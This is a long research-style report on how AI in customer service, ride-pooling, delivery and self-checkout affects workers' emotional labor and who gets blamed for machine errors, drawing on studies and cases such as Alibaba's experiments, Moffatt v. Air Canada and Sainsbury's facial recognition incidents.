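Workers who supervised the AI system did better in their other chats. Customers rated those chats 0.091 points higher than the comparison group's, and the chats were 1.8% shorter. The workers had just as many chats open as before, but they switched away from each one slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other windows. Because the AI system typed for them in some chats, they could concentrate on the ones that needed them.

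The 0.091-point improvement was small but applied to 94% of the chats, while the 0.412-point drop applied to 6%. Together, they come to a gain of about 0.06 points across all chats, close to the researchers' direct estimate of 0.055, which is not statistically significant. Alibaba's service became 3.2% faster overall with no measurable loss of quality.

If both effects stayed the same size, the loss would outweigh the gain once the AI system handled more than about 18% of chats, because 0.091/(0.091 + 0.412) = 0.18. Both effects will probably change, since workers with fewer chats might concentrate even better and newer models might annoy customers less. Still, a company can't assume that the results of a small rollout will hold for a large one.

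### Results from other companies

Li, Cai and Liu (2025), in *Helper or Troublemaker*, found that when an airline put an AI agent in front of its human agents, customers became less likely to complain. The length of calls did not change significantly, though one might expect them to get shorter if the AI has already done part of the work. The effect on the human agents' workload depended on the type of task, partly because customers brought up more new topics once they reached a person. This removes the saving for the company, but some of these customers probably got help with a second problem that they would otherwise have called about later or let drop.

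Fewer complaints at the airline and lower ratings at Taobao don't necessarily contradict each other, because few dissatisfied customers make the effort to complain, while a Taobao customer could give one point out of five with a tap. The two services also differed in language, channel and probably the model they used, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen at a third company.

A randomized experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas at Harvard Business School shows how an earlier chatbot failure can affect the conversation that follows. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, 138 human chat agents gained access over a year to a tool that suggested replies. The researchers analyzed more than 250,000 conversations from December 2020 to November 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. With the tool, agents replied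 22% faster and wrote messages with more empathy, information and solutions.

When a chatbot had already failed customers and a human agent then replied very quickly, they suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and their mood worsened. Slower replies helped to restore their trust. Mentioning a detail from the customer's earlier messages might ease the same suspicion without making anyone wait.

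According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the share of suggested replies that agents copied word for word was 1.8 percentage points lower when the chatbot had just failed to understand the customer. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether the agents had lost confidence in the tool or were trying to sound less like a machine.

The tool also helped less with some problems than with others. It improved mood by about 0.41 points, on a scale that ends at 2, among customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, but by only about 0.26 among those with repeat complaints, a less precise estimate. The person who takes over a conversation may not have the power to fix the problem. One customer of the company, which delivered prepared meals, kept receiving the wrong order because of a new fulfillment center. The agent could only explain the cause and offer credits,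 and the customer replied that this was "not a solution".

In Ni and colleagues' companion experiment at Alibaba, the AI system only drafted messages for workers to send, edit or ignore. Customers gave higher ratings on average, whereas ratings fell when the AI system spoke to customers itself. The share of customers who contacted the service again within three days did not change significantly. The experiments covered different kinds of problems, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that customers care about having a person in the conversation. However, the workers with the best previous ratings did worse with the tool. They spent more time away from the chat, and more of their customers contacted the service again. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that were already working well.

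### Specialist rescuers or mixed roles

A company that expects angry handovers has to decide which workers should take them. It could train specialists to watch the AI system's chats and step in, while other workers handle the rest from start to finish. Specialists might notice trouble sooner and be more willing to deal with it. But they would lose touch with ordinary problems and spend their days with people the AI system had just failed to help. Lu told Tuck School of Business that such workers would need extra training, incentives and recognition, and asked who would want the job.

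In Alibaba's experiment, the same people supervised the AI system and handled their own chats. It had no group of specialists who only supervised, so it did not test the supposed advantages of specialization. The main measured argument for mixing the two roles is the improvement in people's own chats, which specialists would not produce because they would have no chats of their own.

Mixed roles also spread emotional escalations across many workers. The 302 workers received 972 of them in 17 days, or about three each. Two specialists handling them all would each have faced almost 30 upset or suspicious customers a day. Chat durations and ratings do not measure the exhaustion that such work can cause.

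For a service like Taobao's in 2024, it seems better to have each worker handle both ordinary and rescued chats, preferably with an earlier alarm and a quality bonus for the rescued ones. The case for mixing weakens as the AI system takes over more routine contacts, because fewer ordinary chats are left to mix in.

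## The emotional work of delivering and repairing machine decisions

The exhaustion that comes from calming people down all day rarely appears in company data, so most researchers who study it ask the workers. The claim that AI shifts emotional labor onto workers is based largely on their answers. One of the most detailed accounts comes from drivers in South Korea who follow a route that software sets and keeps changing while they drive.

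### Drivers who apologize for the route

Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a ride-pooling service that Hyundai Motor Group operates in South Korea. Passengers going to different places share each vehicle. Software matches the riders, sets the order of the stops, estimates arrival times, and changes the route when a new booking comes in. The drivers are employees, with an average age of almost 58. Passengers can rate each trip, and the ratings count toward the driver's evaluation.

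The software is designed to serve its passengers efficiently as a group, so it regularly makes decisions that are good overall but bad for one of them. Suppose a passenger is five minutes from home when the system adds a pickup in the other direction. Her trip now takes fifteen more minutes, but someone else waits five minutes for a ride instead of thirty. The decision is good by the system's standards, but the passenger sees only that the vehicle has turned around.

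Sohn and colleagues mainly argue that frontstage mediation work arises even when the software runs as designed. The supermarket attendant with the override code was compensating for a stalled machine, whereas a Shucle driver often faces a passenger who dislikes a decision that was correct by the system's standards. Better software might produce fewer detours, but some passengers will have to wait for others as long as strangers share a vehicle.

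Drivers handled these moments in four ways. The first, which Sohn and colleagues call anticipating, often began before the passenger had noticed anything. Drivers silently judged how upset the passenger was likely to be. One driver said that when a detour appeared on the screen, "I already start watching the passenger's reaction through the rearview mirror". If the passenger did get upset, drivers absorbed the frustration by apologizing, sympathizing and keeping a calm tone. "I apologize like I'm the one who's late," another driver said, explaining that passengers would otherwise delete the app and never come back.

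Drivers have little training in how the software chooses routes and little information about why a route has changed. When passengers ask, drivers offer a plausible explanation, such as that another passenger has joined or that this is the most efficient route overall. The explanation may be wrong, but silence tends to make passengers distrust the driver. Drivers also adjust trips by taking a shortcut or letting someone out near the official stop. One admitted to speeding when delays had built up.

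Of the drivers' tasks, only absorbing is clearly emotional labor in Hochschild's sense. Anticipating and translating are mental work that drivers do to keep passengers from getting angry, and recalibrating can get a driver reprimanded or cause an accident.

The interviews also can't show that automation increased this work. Bus drivers apologized for late buses long before software set their routes, and a human dispatcher could have ordered the same detour. One likely difference is that a driver can ask a dispatcher for the reason, or argue with the decision. Sohn and colleagues call their concept preliminary, and all 16 drivers worked for the same service.

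### Couriers and the dot on the map

Food delivery keeps the courier and the customer apart for most of the job, but the customer can watch the courier on a live map. For *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese delivery platforms. The platforms' software often gives a courier several orders and influences the sequence of deliveries. The customer sees a moving dot, a route and a countdown, but not the courier's other orders, a slow kitchen, a locked gate or a lost phone signal.

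Customers filled these gaps with guesses about the courier's character. When the dot stopped, some assumed the courier was dawdling or eating. When it turned away, one customer concluded the courier had slipped in somebody else's order and was "playing tricks". Many treated the estimated arrival time as a promise the courier had made. One courier explained that customers contact the courier wherever in the chain the problem began, because the courier is the easiest person to reach.

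Couriers therefore messaged customers to explain delays before anyone complained, and they apologized for the decisions of kitchens and dispatch software. They also changed how they worked so that they would look right on the map. One had learned to keep moving because a pause looks like a problem. Another avoided shortcuts that passed through areas without a signal, where the dot would disappear. A third sometimes delivered a distant order first because its status seemed more likely to prompt a complaint.

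Meng and colleagues call this "anticipatory data management" and distinguish it from emotional labor because it concerns the route, the pace and the stops, not the display of feeling. The distinction is useful because anyone who counts only emotional labor will miss this work. For example, a courier who takes a longer route because a customer might get angry uses extra time and fuel but doesn't have to display any feeling.

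The evidence that technology increased the work is a little stronger here than at Shucle. Before live maps, customers couldn't see that a courier had stood still outside a restaurant for four minutes, so the maps gave them new reasons for suspicion. But Meng and colleagues have no interviews from before the maps, and their findings may partly reflect Chinese platforms' rules, under which a complaint can lead to a fine. Some couriers ignored how they looked on the map. Another acknowledged that some colleagues take on too many orders, so customers' suspicions are sometimes right.

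Much of this burden seems avoidable, since workers explain delays partly because the platform does not. Customers told the researchers that they could accept a late meal if they knew the reason, and the platform often has information that would help. Telling customers that four orders were ahead of theirs in the kitchen, for example, would save the courier a message and possibly an apology.

### Cashiers who blame the machine

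Shop workers have an option that drivers and couriers mostly lack, because the customer can see the machine. For *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 American states about self-checkout. Pseudo-automation is technology that seems to automate a job but passes it to an unpaid customer. Self-checkout is a borderline case of automation, since the machine does only a little of the core task. But the cashier is in a familiar position, because the customer deals with the machine first and a person comes over when something has gone wrong.

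A cashier at an ordinary register serves one customer at a time and follows a routine, but a cashier at self-checkout watches several customers, and almost every conversation starts with a problem. One grocery cashier described having to calm down shoppers who made a mistake, got angry and called the machine a waste of time. When another went to remove organic lemons that a customer had rung up by accident, she noticed two unpaid items in the bag and asked about them, and the customer swore at her. Cashiers also disliked having to watch people, which one called "stalky".

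One of cashiers' two main ways of keeping the peace was to blame the machine, whether or not it had made a mistake, which Moradi and colleagues call scapegoating. When a theft alert went off, one cashier would say something like "you know how computers are". At another store, employees ran after people who had left without paying and told them their card hadn't gone through. A dollar-store cashier said customers usually responded with "Stupid computers", which put customer and cashier on the same side.

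The other technique is hyperservicing, which means being so attentive that a potential thief gives up. An employee at a home-improvement store described asking people whether they were finding everything and what they were building with all those tools. After such questions, customers had abandoned several carts of expensive goods near the exit, and the team recovered them. This is a pure form of emotional labor, because the worker acts friendly while feeling suspicious.

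Scapegoating the machine depends on its bad reputation. Suppose an attendant answers 100 theft alerts a day and only 10 are real. The attendant can easily blame the machine because it is usually wrong. If better detection reduces the false alerts to 5, the attendant has only 15 awkward encounters, but in 10 of them the shopper really hasn't paid, and everybody knows that the machine is usually right. Moradi and colleagues expect that more accurate systems could help workers by making conflicts rarer or hurt them by taking away their best excuse.

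Not all the cashiers thought the job had become worse. Some found self-checkout more interesting or less tiring than scanning, and one felt more pressure at the ordinary register, where managers timed transactions. Ordinary registers also got harder because customers with a few items went to the machines, leaving the full carts to the cashiers. Only two of the 22 were no longer working as cashiers, so the sample includes few people who quit because of stress. Moradi and colleagues recruited the first ten partly through a worker-rights group and an online forum for retail employees. In case those ten were unusually critical, they found the other twelve through Facebook advertisements, and the two groups gave similar accounts.

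### Self-checkout and rude customers

In a larger survey, workers reported worse treatment from customers when their workplace had self-checkout. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (2024) comes from the Shift Project, which Daniel Schneider of Harvard and Kristen Harknett of the University of California, San Francisco, run to survey hourly workers at large American retail and food chains. In a sample of 15,362 workers, those with self-checkout in their workplace were 14% more likely to say that customers never or rarely treated them with respect, and 12% more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them.

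These are relative differences, and the absolute ones are small. Other figures in the report suggest that about 15% of workers have each problem, so a 14% increase means that roughly two more workers in every hundred are disrespected.

The Shift Project attributes the difference mainly to understaffing. In stores with self-checkout, 29% of workers said there were always too few people to do the work, compared with 23% in other stores. In stores that were always short of staff, 26% of workers reported disrespect, compared with 12% elsewhere. If both gaps were causal, understaffing would account for about 0.8 percentage points of the difference (0.06 × 14), which is less than half. The rest would have to come from something else, such as irritating machines, the policing that Moradi and colleagues describe, or differences between the stores.

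Differences between stores could plausibly explain the correlation. The Shift Project's analysis adjusts for workers' age, education, pay, schedules and union coverage, among other things, but its listed controls don't include store type. Self-checkout was reported by 58% of grocery workers and 5% of clothing store workers, and grocery and clothing shoppers may behave differently. The survey also compares workers at different stores rather than following stores before and after they installed the machines. The Shift Project recruited respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which may attract people with complaints, although weighting the sample to resemble the national workforce didn't change the results. The correlation is in the direction the claim predicts, but it is weak evidence of causation.

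Similar problems limit what a University of Leicester survey can show. According to The Grocer, a trade magazine, the university surveyed more than 6,000 self-checkout supervisors for the industry group ECR Retail Loss. A third received verbal abuse several times a week. Most (84%) thought that one person should oversee no more than six machines, but 38% had to oversee seven or more. Without a comparable figure for cashiers at ordinary registers, we can't tell whether the machines cause the abuse. But management, not the technology, clearly determines how many machines each person oversees.

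### More complaints in call centers

The most direct figures on whether emotional labor has grown come from South Korea. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports on a survey of 168 call center workers conducted between September and November 2025 by the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions. The workers reported an average of 8.55 complaints a day before their workplaces introduced AI and 10.08 afterward, an increase of 18%. Of those surveyed, 63.1% had dealt with complaints caused by AI, and 60.8% said their working conditions had worsened. Only 1.5% said management had consulted workers before introducing the software.

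The sample is small, and the institute belongs to a union federation that has an interest in showing harm. Some of the 168 worked at call centers without AI, and the "before" figure probably depends on memory, which anger at a new system could easily distort. But the institute also surveyed 706 customers who had used AI systems at call centers, and 54.2% were dissatisfied, while 18% were satisfied. More said the AI had not helped with their problem (40.8%) than said it had (35%). This makes the workers' reports of irritated callers believable, though not the exact numbers.

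An 18% increase could also occur without anyone being angry at the software. In the invented support center, where the AI system finished most of the simple contacts, an agent met 29% more upset callers a day only because the remaining contacts were harder. This kind of sorting could produce the whole Korean increase, but it can't explain why almost two thirds of the workers had met complaints about the AI itself. Probably both sorting and anger at the AI occurred, and the survey can't separate their effects. This matters to a manager because better software might prevent anger at a failed bot but would leave workers with an even harder mix of calls.

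Agents at a call center in Vienna described how that anger reaches them. Oder's master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and the Quest for Sociological and Political Imagination* (2023), draws on interviews with eleven agents and three members of the works council, which represents employees within the company. Voice menus misheard callers or sent them to the wrong department, and chatbots repeatedly gave them wrong answers. Callers were furious by the time they reached an agent, who had to calm them down before starting on the original problem. "You can yell at the robot all you want; it just doesn't react," one agent said, adding that it was much more fun to give an employee hell.

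The interviews date from March 2023, so the software made mistakes that a 2026 model would probably avoid. The agents also had other reasons for strain, above all pressure to sell extra products to people who had called to complain. They didn't see all emotional labor as a burden. Many were proud of turning difficult conversations around, and they considered this the part of the job they did better than any machine.

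Workers can also protect themselves by putting less effort into such conversations, as Alibaba's workers apparently did with angry customers. So more angry callers don't always mean proportionally more emotional labor.

### When the AI works for the agent

The studies with the best data tend to reach more favorable conclusions, and they look at a different kind of software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,179 chat agents who supported customers of a large business software company. A tool built on one of OpenAI's language models read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

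Customers became friendlier after the tool arrived. The researchers used a language model to score customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the average rose by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation, from 0.14. The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%. Among agents in their first six months, the rate of quitting fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust this last result less than the others, because the company may have given the tool first to people it expected to stay.

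Friendlier customers should make the job less draining, but the researchers didn't measure how the agents felt. The agents' messages averaged 0.89 before the tool arrived and barely changed afterward, because they were already about as polite as the scale allows, as their training required. The score measures the politeness they displayed but doesn't measure the effort behind it, which is what interested Hochschild.

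In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas report on agents' moods at the meal delivery company where they also studied response times. At the end of each workday in 2021, the agents rated their mood on a seven-point scale from very unhappy to very happy. The company randomly chose the date on which each chat agent received a tool that suggested replies.

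The tool improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat, but this gain was hidden in the average for all agents, which fell. Newer agents benefited most, and without the tool an average agent needed more than a year of experience to feel as happy as a new agent who had it. The drop in the average came from agents who also worked on the phone or by email, where the tool wasn't available. On days when they did that work, they felt worse than colleagues who had never used the tool, most likely because they missed it.

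The tool also made agents less likely to end the day in a bad mood, but less likely to end it very happy. In interviews, agents said they found it rewarding to solve a customer's problem, and Zhang and Narayandas suggest that clicking on suggested replies makes it less clear who solved it. The agents in Vienna also took pride in solving customers' problems. If the software provides the sympathetic sentence, workers may have less emotional labor to do but also take less pride in their work.

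Even software that only assists can create extra work. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a power company's call center in southern China. The agents' AI assistant transcribed calls, filled in forms and labeled customers' emotions. Agents valued the transcript because it saved them from typing and from remembering addresses. When one agent's headset lost sound, he continued the call by reading the transcript. But the assistant split up phone numbers, struggled with strong accents and Cantonese, and wrote long summaries that agents had to cut down to the company's standard terms.

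The emotion labels were the only feature aimed at the emotional side of the job, and most agents ignored them. The software seemed to judge anger by volume, so it flagged callers who were only speaking loudly. Agents could already hear whether a caller was upset. Most of the extra work was checking and correcting, which is tiresome but not emotional labor. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the agents' psychological burden rose or fell overall. Some of the researchers work for the power company, and all the agents came from one regional center.

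Other researchers have tried to ease emotional labor directly with software. For *AI on My Shoulder*, Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues (2025) created Care-Pilot, an assistant that gives workers a supportive message when a client is rude, much as a colleague might. It encourages the worker to see the situation differently, for example by considering what might be bothering the client. In Hochschild's terms, Care-Pilot coaches workers in deep acting to try to spare them the strain of a forced smile.

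Das Swain and colleagues compared 665 support messages, some from Care-Pilot and some from service workers who wrote as if to a coworker. A group of 143 service workers rated Care-Pilot's messages as more sincere and more useful as a guide to action. Twenty workers then tried the system in a simulation where a language model played rude clients. They said it helped them stop dwelling on negative thoughts and see the client as a person, but couldn't replace colleagues who had been through the same thing.

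That is a promising result for a prototype, but nobody in the study used Care-Pilot on a real shift, so the study can't show whether the messages would still help after a hundred rude clients or become one more thing to read. The tool also doesn't address the cause of the rudeness. If customers are angry because a chatbot has wasted their time, a company that bought Care-Pilot would be using one AI system to help its workers cope with the effects of another, whereas fixing the chatbot would help both workers and customers.

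### Who reaches the customer first

The two groups of findings differ mainly in the AI's place in the encounter. In Vienna and at many Korean call centers, customers deal with the software before they reach a person. By then they have lost time and have a second grievance, and the software has already handled the easy cases. Self-checkout attendants are in much the same position. Drivers and couriers have to deliver a decision made before they spoke to the customer, though they don't take over a failed conversation. When the software instead suggests replies to an agent, the agent meets the customer first and can often solve the problem faster, so the customer has less to be angry about.

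Alibaba's experiments also support this, since customer ratings fell when the AI system spoke to customers directly and rose when it only drafted a worker's messages. But the ratings only reflect customers' opinions, and a worker may find a chat exhausting even when the customer rates it highly.

The two groups of studies also differ in ways unrelated to the AI's position. Most of the unfavorable findings come from what workers told interviewers or a union institute, and many concern phone calls or in-person meetings. The favorable findings come from text chat at companies that gave researchers access to their data, which a company whose new software had failed badly might not have done. Being shouted at over the phone is also probably harder to take than receiving an angry message in a text chat.

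The experiment at the meal delivery company is a partial check on this. Its agents reported their own moods, as workers in the critical studies did, and those who worked only in chat still felt better with the tool. Some customers had already dealt with a chatbot before they reached an agent. So software that helps agents can improve their job even when customers go through a chatbot first, though the experiment didn't measure how much harm the chatbot did.

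A cleaner test would randomly send some agents' customers through a chatbot first, let the others go straight to a person, and ask all the agents about their mood at the end of each day. None of these studies did that. For now, workers' accounts and the Korean complaint figures make it plausible that AI shifts emotional labor onto workers in services where customers deal with the software first. The claim is wrong for AI in customer service as a whole, because some agents' customers became friendlier and some agents' moods improved.

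Better models will probably reduce the work of repairing machine errors more than the work of delivering machine decisions. A voice assistant that understands a Viennese caller the first time won't send an angry person to an agent. Sohn and colleagues expect bank employees to face the same emotional work when software turns down a loan. Even if the refusal is correct, the applicant will still be upset, and the employee will have to respond.

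## Who is blamed when the machine is wrong

If software refuses a loan by mistake, the bank employee who passes on the refusal may be the only person the applicant can accuse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. The person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense.

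### The accidents behind the idea

Elish developed the concept from well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The managers, who had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running, received much less attention.

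In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

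Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, regardless of how well the handover works. So if a handover goes badly but the software met its standard, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because a software error made it look as if no dose had been delivered, and the technicians had no way of knowing otherwise. The accidents became public almost two years after the first one, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a publicized accident, before anyone has investigated. Blame also depends on whether the operator could see that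 something was wrong and whether the system did what its designers intended.

Four or five famous accidents can't show how often operators get too much of the blame. Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots made mistakes. She argues that their share of the blame was too large, but she has no measure of what the right share would be. Her claim is easier to test in parts, by asking whom the public blames, whom the employer blames, and who pays.

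### Whom the public blames

Experiments can keep the mistake the same and change only who makes it. For *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) had Americans read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In some versions, they rated the car's manufacturer instead of the car.

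In one type of crash, the main driver was steering correctly and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the second driver, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. In the other type, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the person more than the machine in all five studies, though by varying amounts.

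| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the person (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Crash with a choice between hitting one person and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | The same mock news article | 2.6 |

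Studies 4 and 5 used the same materials, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 probably comes from the difference in participants. The representative sample is the best guide to public opinion, and it blamed both parties heavily, giving the machine about 66 points and the person slightly more. The public as a whole therefore seems to blame the person more than the machine, but only by a little.

Having a person involved made a larger difference to the machine's blame score. In Study 2, a fully automated car that hit the pedestrian scored 75.6. The machine's score was 59.5 when a person was supposed to supervise it and 48.5 when it was supervising a person. In Study 1, a human partner reduced the machine's score by 11 to 15 points more than a second machine did, so sharing the driving doesn't fully explain the drop. If the same holds in customer service, a company that puts a person next to its software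 gets some protection from blame, whether or not the person could have prevented the mistake.

Studies of vehicles with no human driver have mixed findings on who is blamed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, reviews earlier research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible for a crash, in part because the occupants should have foreseen the danger. But in another study it reviews, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated car caused a crash than when a human driver did.

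Marketing research offers a closer comparison to late parcels and refused refunds than fatal crashes do. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared customers' reactions to the same offer from an AI system and from a person. When the offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from the AI system. When it was better than expected, they responded better to a person. Garvey and colleagues' explanation is that people assume a machine is neither greedy nor kind, so a bad offer from it annoys them less and a good one pleases them less.

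Suppose a customer expects a refund of $200 and the software decides on $120. According to these results, the customer will resent a worker who announces the $120 more than they would resent the software, because they may suspect the worker of holding money back. A worker who delivers an automated refusal may therefore lose goodwill. Garvey and colleagues also discuss the ethical problem that a company could use AI to make customers accept poor offers.

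The advantage may not last, because today's language models sound much more like people than the chatbots of a few years ago. Garvey and colleagues found that making an AI system more humanlike leads customers to see stronger intentions behind its offers, and the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* warns that a humanlike AI system can arouse suspicion when it delivers bad news. Customers who want help rather than a price may also react differently. On Taobao, ratings fell when the AI system dealt with customers directly.

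### Managers who blame the AI

A study by Boston University and the consultancy BCG found blame moving the other way, from people to AI. The March 2026 version of the paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers, 23% of whom said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. About a week later, managers had 20 minutes to check five documents with deliberate errors. Every group got the same documents, but one group read that its members had drafted them with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" they supervised, and a third that the drafts came from a human employee named Alex.

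Across the 813 managers in the final analysis, labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their org charts, those who thought an AI employee had written the drafts did worse at finding errors than those who thought they had used an AI tool. Their score, which rewards catching errors and penalizes false alarms, was about 0.07 lower, from a base of 0.44. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents, they still gave themselves the largest share, but it was about 42 points instead of 51, and they gave the AI system about 27 instead of 19.

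They were also more likely to ask for an additional review (72%, up from 50%). The experiment paid managers who asked for one if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalized those who asked after catching most of them. These managers had checked less well, so some of the extra requests were sensible, but in a real company somebody else would have had to do the additional reviews.

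The result comes from a small group. If 23% of the final sample had AI agents on their charts, that is roughly 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues checked whether the managers' own AI use, industry or company size could explain the pattern, and found that none did. In the press, Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) both present the effects as if they applied to everyone in the experiment. The BCG article reports an 18% drop in errors found.

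This study and the car experiments seem to conflict, but different people were assigning the blame. Readers of the crash stories were judging strangers and had nothing at stake. The managers were dividing responsibility for work they had just approved, so they had a reason to shift some of it to the AI. The AI's official place on the chart probably made blaming it more plausible.

Outsiders are likely to blame the worker if the worker seems to have had a chance to prevent the mistake, as when passengers rate a ride-pooling driver. Workers explaining a mistake are likely to blame the machine if the listener already knows that it makes mistakes, as cashiers did with the self-checkout.

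### An airline and its chatbot

When a dispute reaches a court or tribunal, the employer has to take a position on who was at fault. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. But the airline did not accept claims after travel, as another page of its website correctly stated.

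In February 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The employee pointed out that the answer had included a link to the correct policy. The airline still did not pay the refund.

At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and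 fees.

People often say that Air Canada claimed in this case that its chatbot was a legal person, but that was Rivers's paraphrase. The airline's own argument would also have covered a human phone agent. No worker had made the mistake, and Air Canada did not blame one. It tried unsuccessfully to shift responsibility to the chatbot and to a customer who hadn't followed a link.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple and could apply to most companies with a chatbot. The ruling's practical effect on who pays is more limited. Moffatt had a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months, and waited 15 months from the chatbot's answer to the decision. A customer who had heard the same wrong deadline from a voice assistant might have had no proof. Many people also wouldn't pursue a few hundred dollars for that long, and would bear the loss themselves.

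### A supermarket and its cameras

In the London supermarket case, Sainsbury's blamed its staff. On January 27, 2026, employees at its Elephant and Castle store approached Warren Rajah, told him to leave, and took his shopping. The store used facial recognition software from Facewatch, which compares shoppers' faces with a database of reported offenders. According to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*, staff had confused Rajah with another man in the store who was in the database.

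Sainsbury's apologized and offered Rajah a £75 voucher. It said the incident was "not an issue with the facial recognition technology", and Facewatch called it human error. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph to learn that he wasn't in its database. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that Facewatch directed him back to the supermarket and said it "did not play any part" in staff approaching him.

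The companies' account may well be accurate. If the software correctly recognized the other man, the mistake happened when an employee looked for him in the store. But, as with the autopilot, the standard used to judge the software leaves out the handover to a person. Sainsbury's says the system is 99.98% accurate and that trained staff review every alert before anyone acts. Suppose this means 2 in 10,000 alerts are wrong, and that staff approach the wrong shopper after 1 in 500 correct alerts. Then, for every 10,000 alerts, about 20 innocent people would be stopped because of staff mistakes and up to 2 because of the software. The whole system would be much less accurate than 99.98%, even though that figure would be correct for the software.

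A similar incident followed in East Dulwich in August, when staff told Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, to leave a Sainsbury's although he had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card at the self-checkout. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's said employees had mishandled a valid alert. The company suspended facial recognition at that store and, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*, gave Arnold a £150 voucher, which he donated to a food bank.

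Two cases can't establish an error rate when the total number of alerts is unknown. But if staff keep confusing one shopper with another after correct alerts, the cause is more likely to be the way they receive the alerts than individual carelessness. A better photograph or the person's location in the store might help more than another reminder to be careful.

Critics did not accept the retailer's explanation. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told The Independent that companies usually offer little more than an apology once they admit that "the tech got it wrong". Sainsbury's blamed its staff and Chaggar blamed the technology, while the shoppers bore most of the harm. Calling the mistake human error wouldn't necessarily save Sainsbury's money, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. The main benefit would be protecting confidence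 in the software.

### How blame changes what people do

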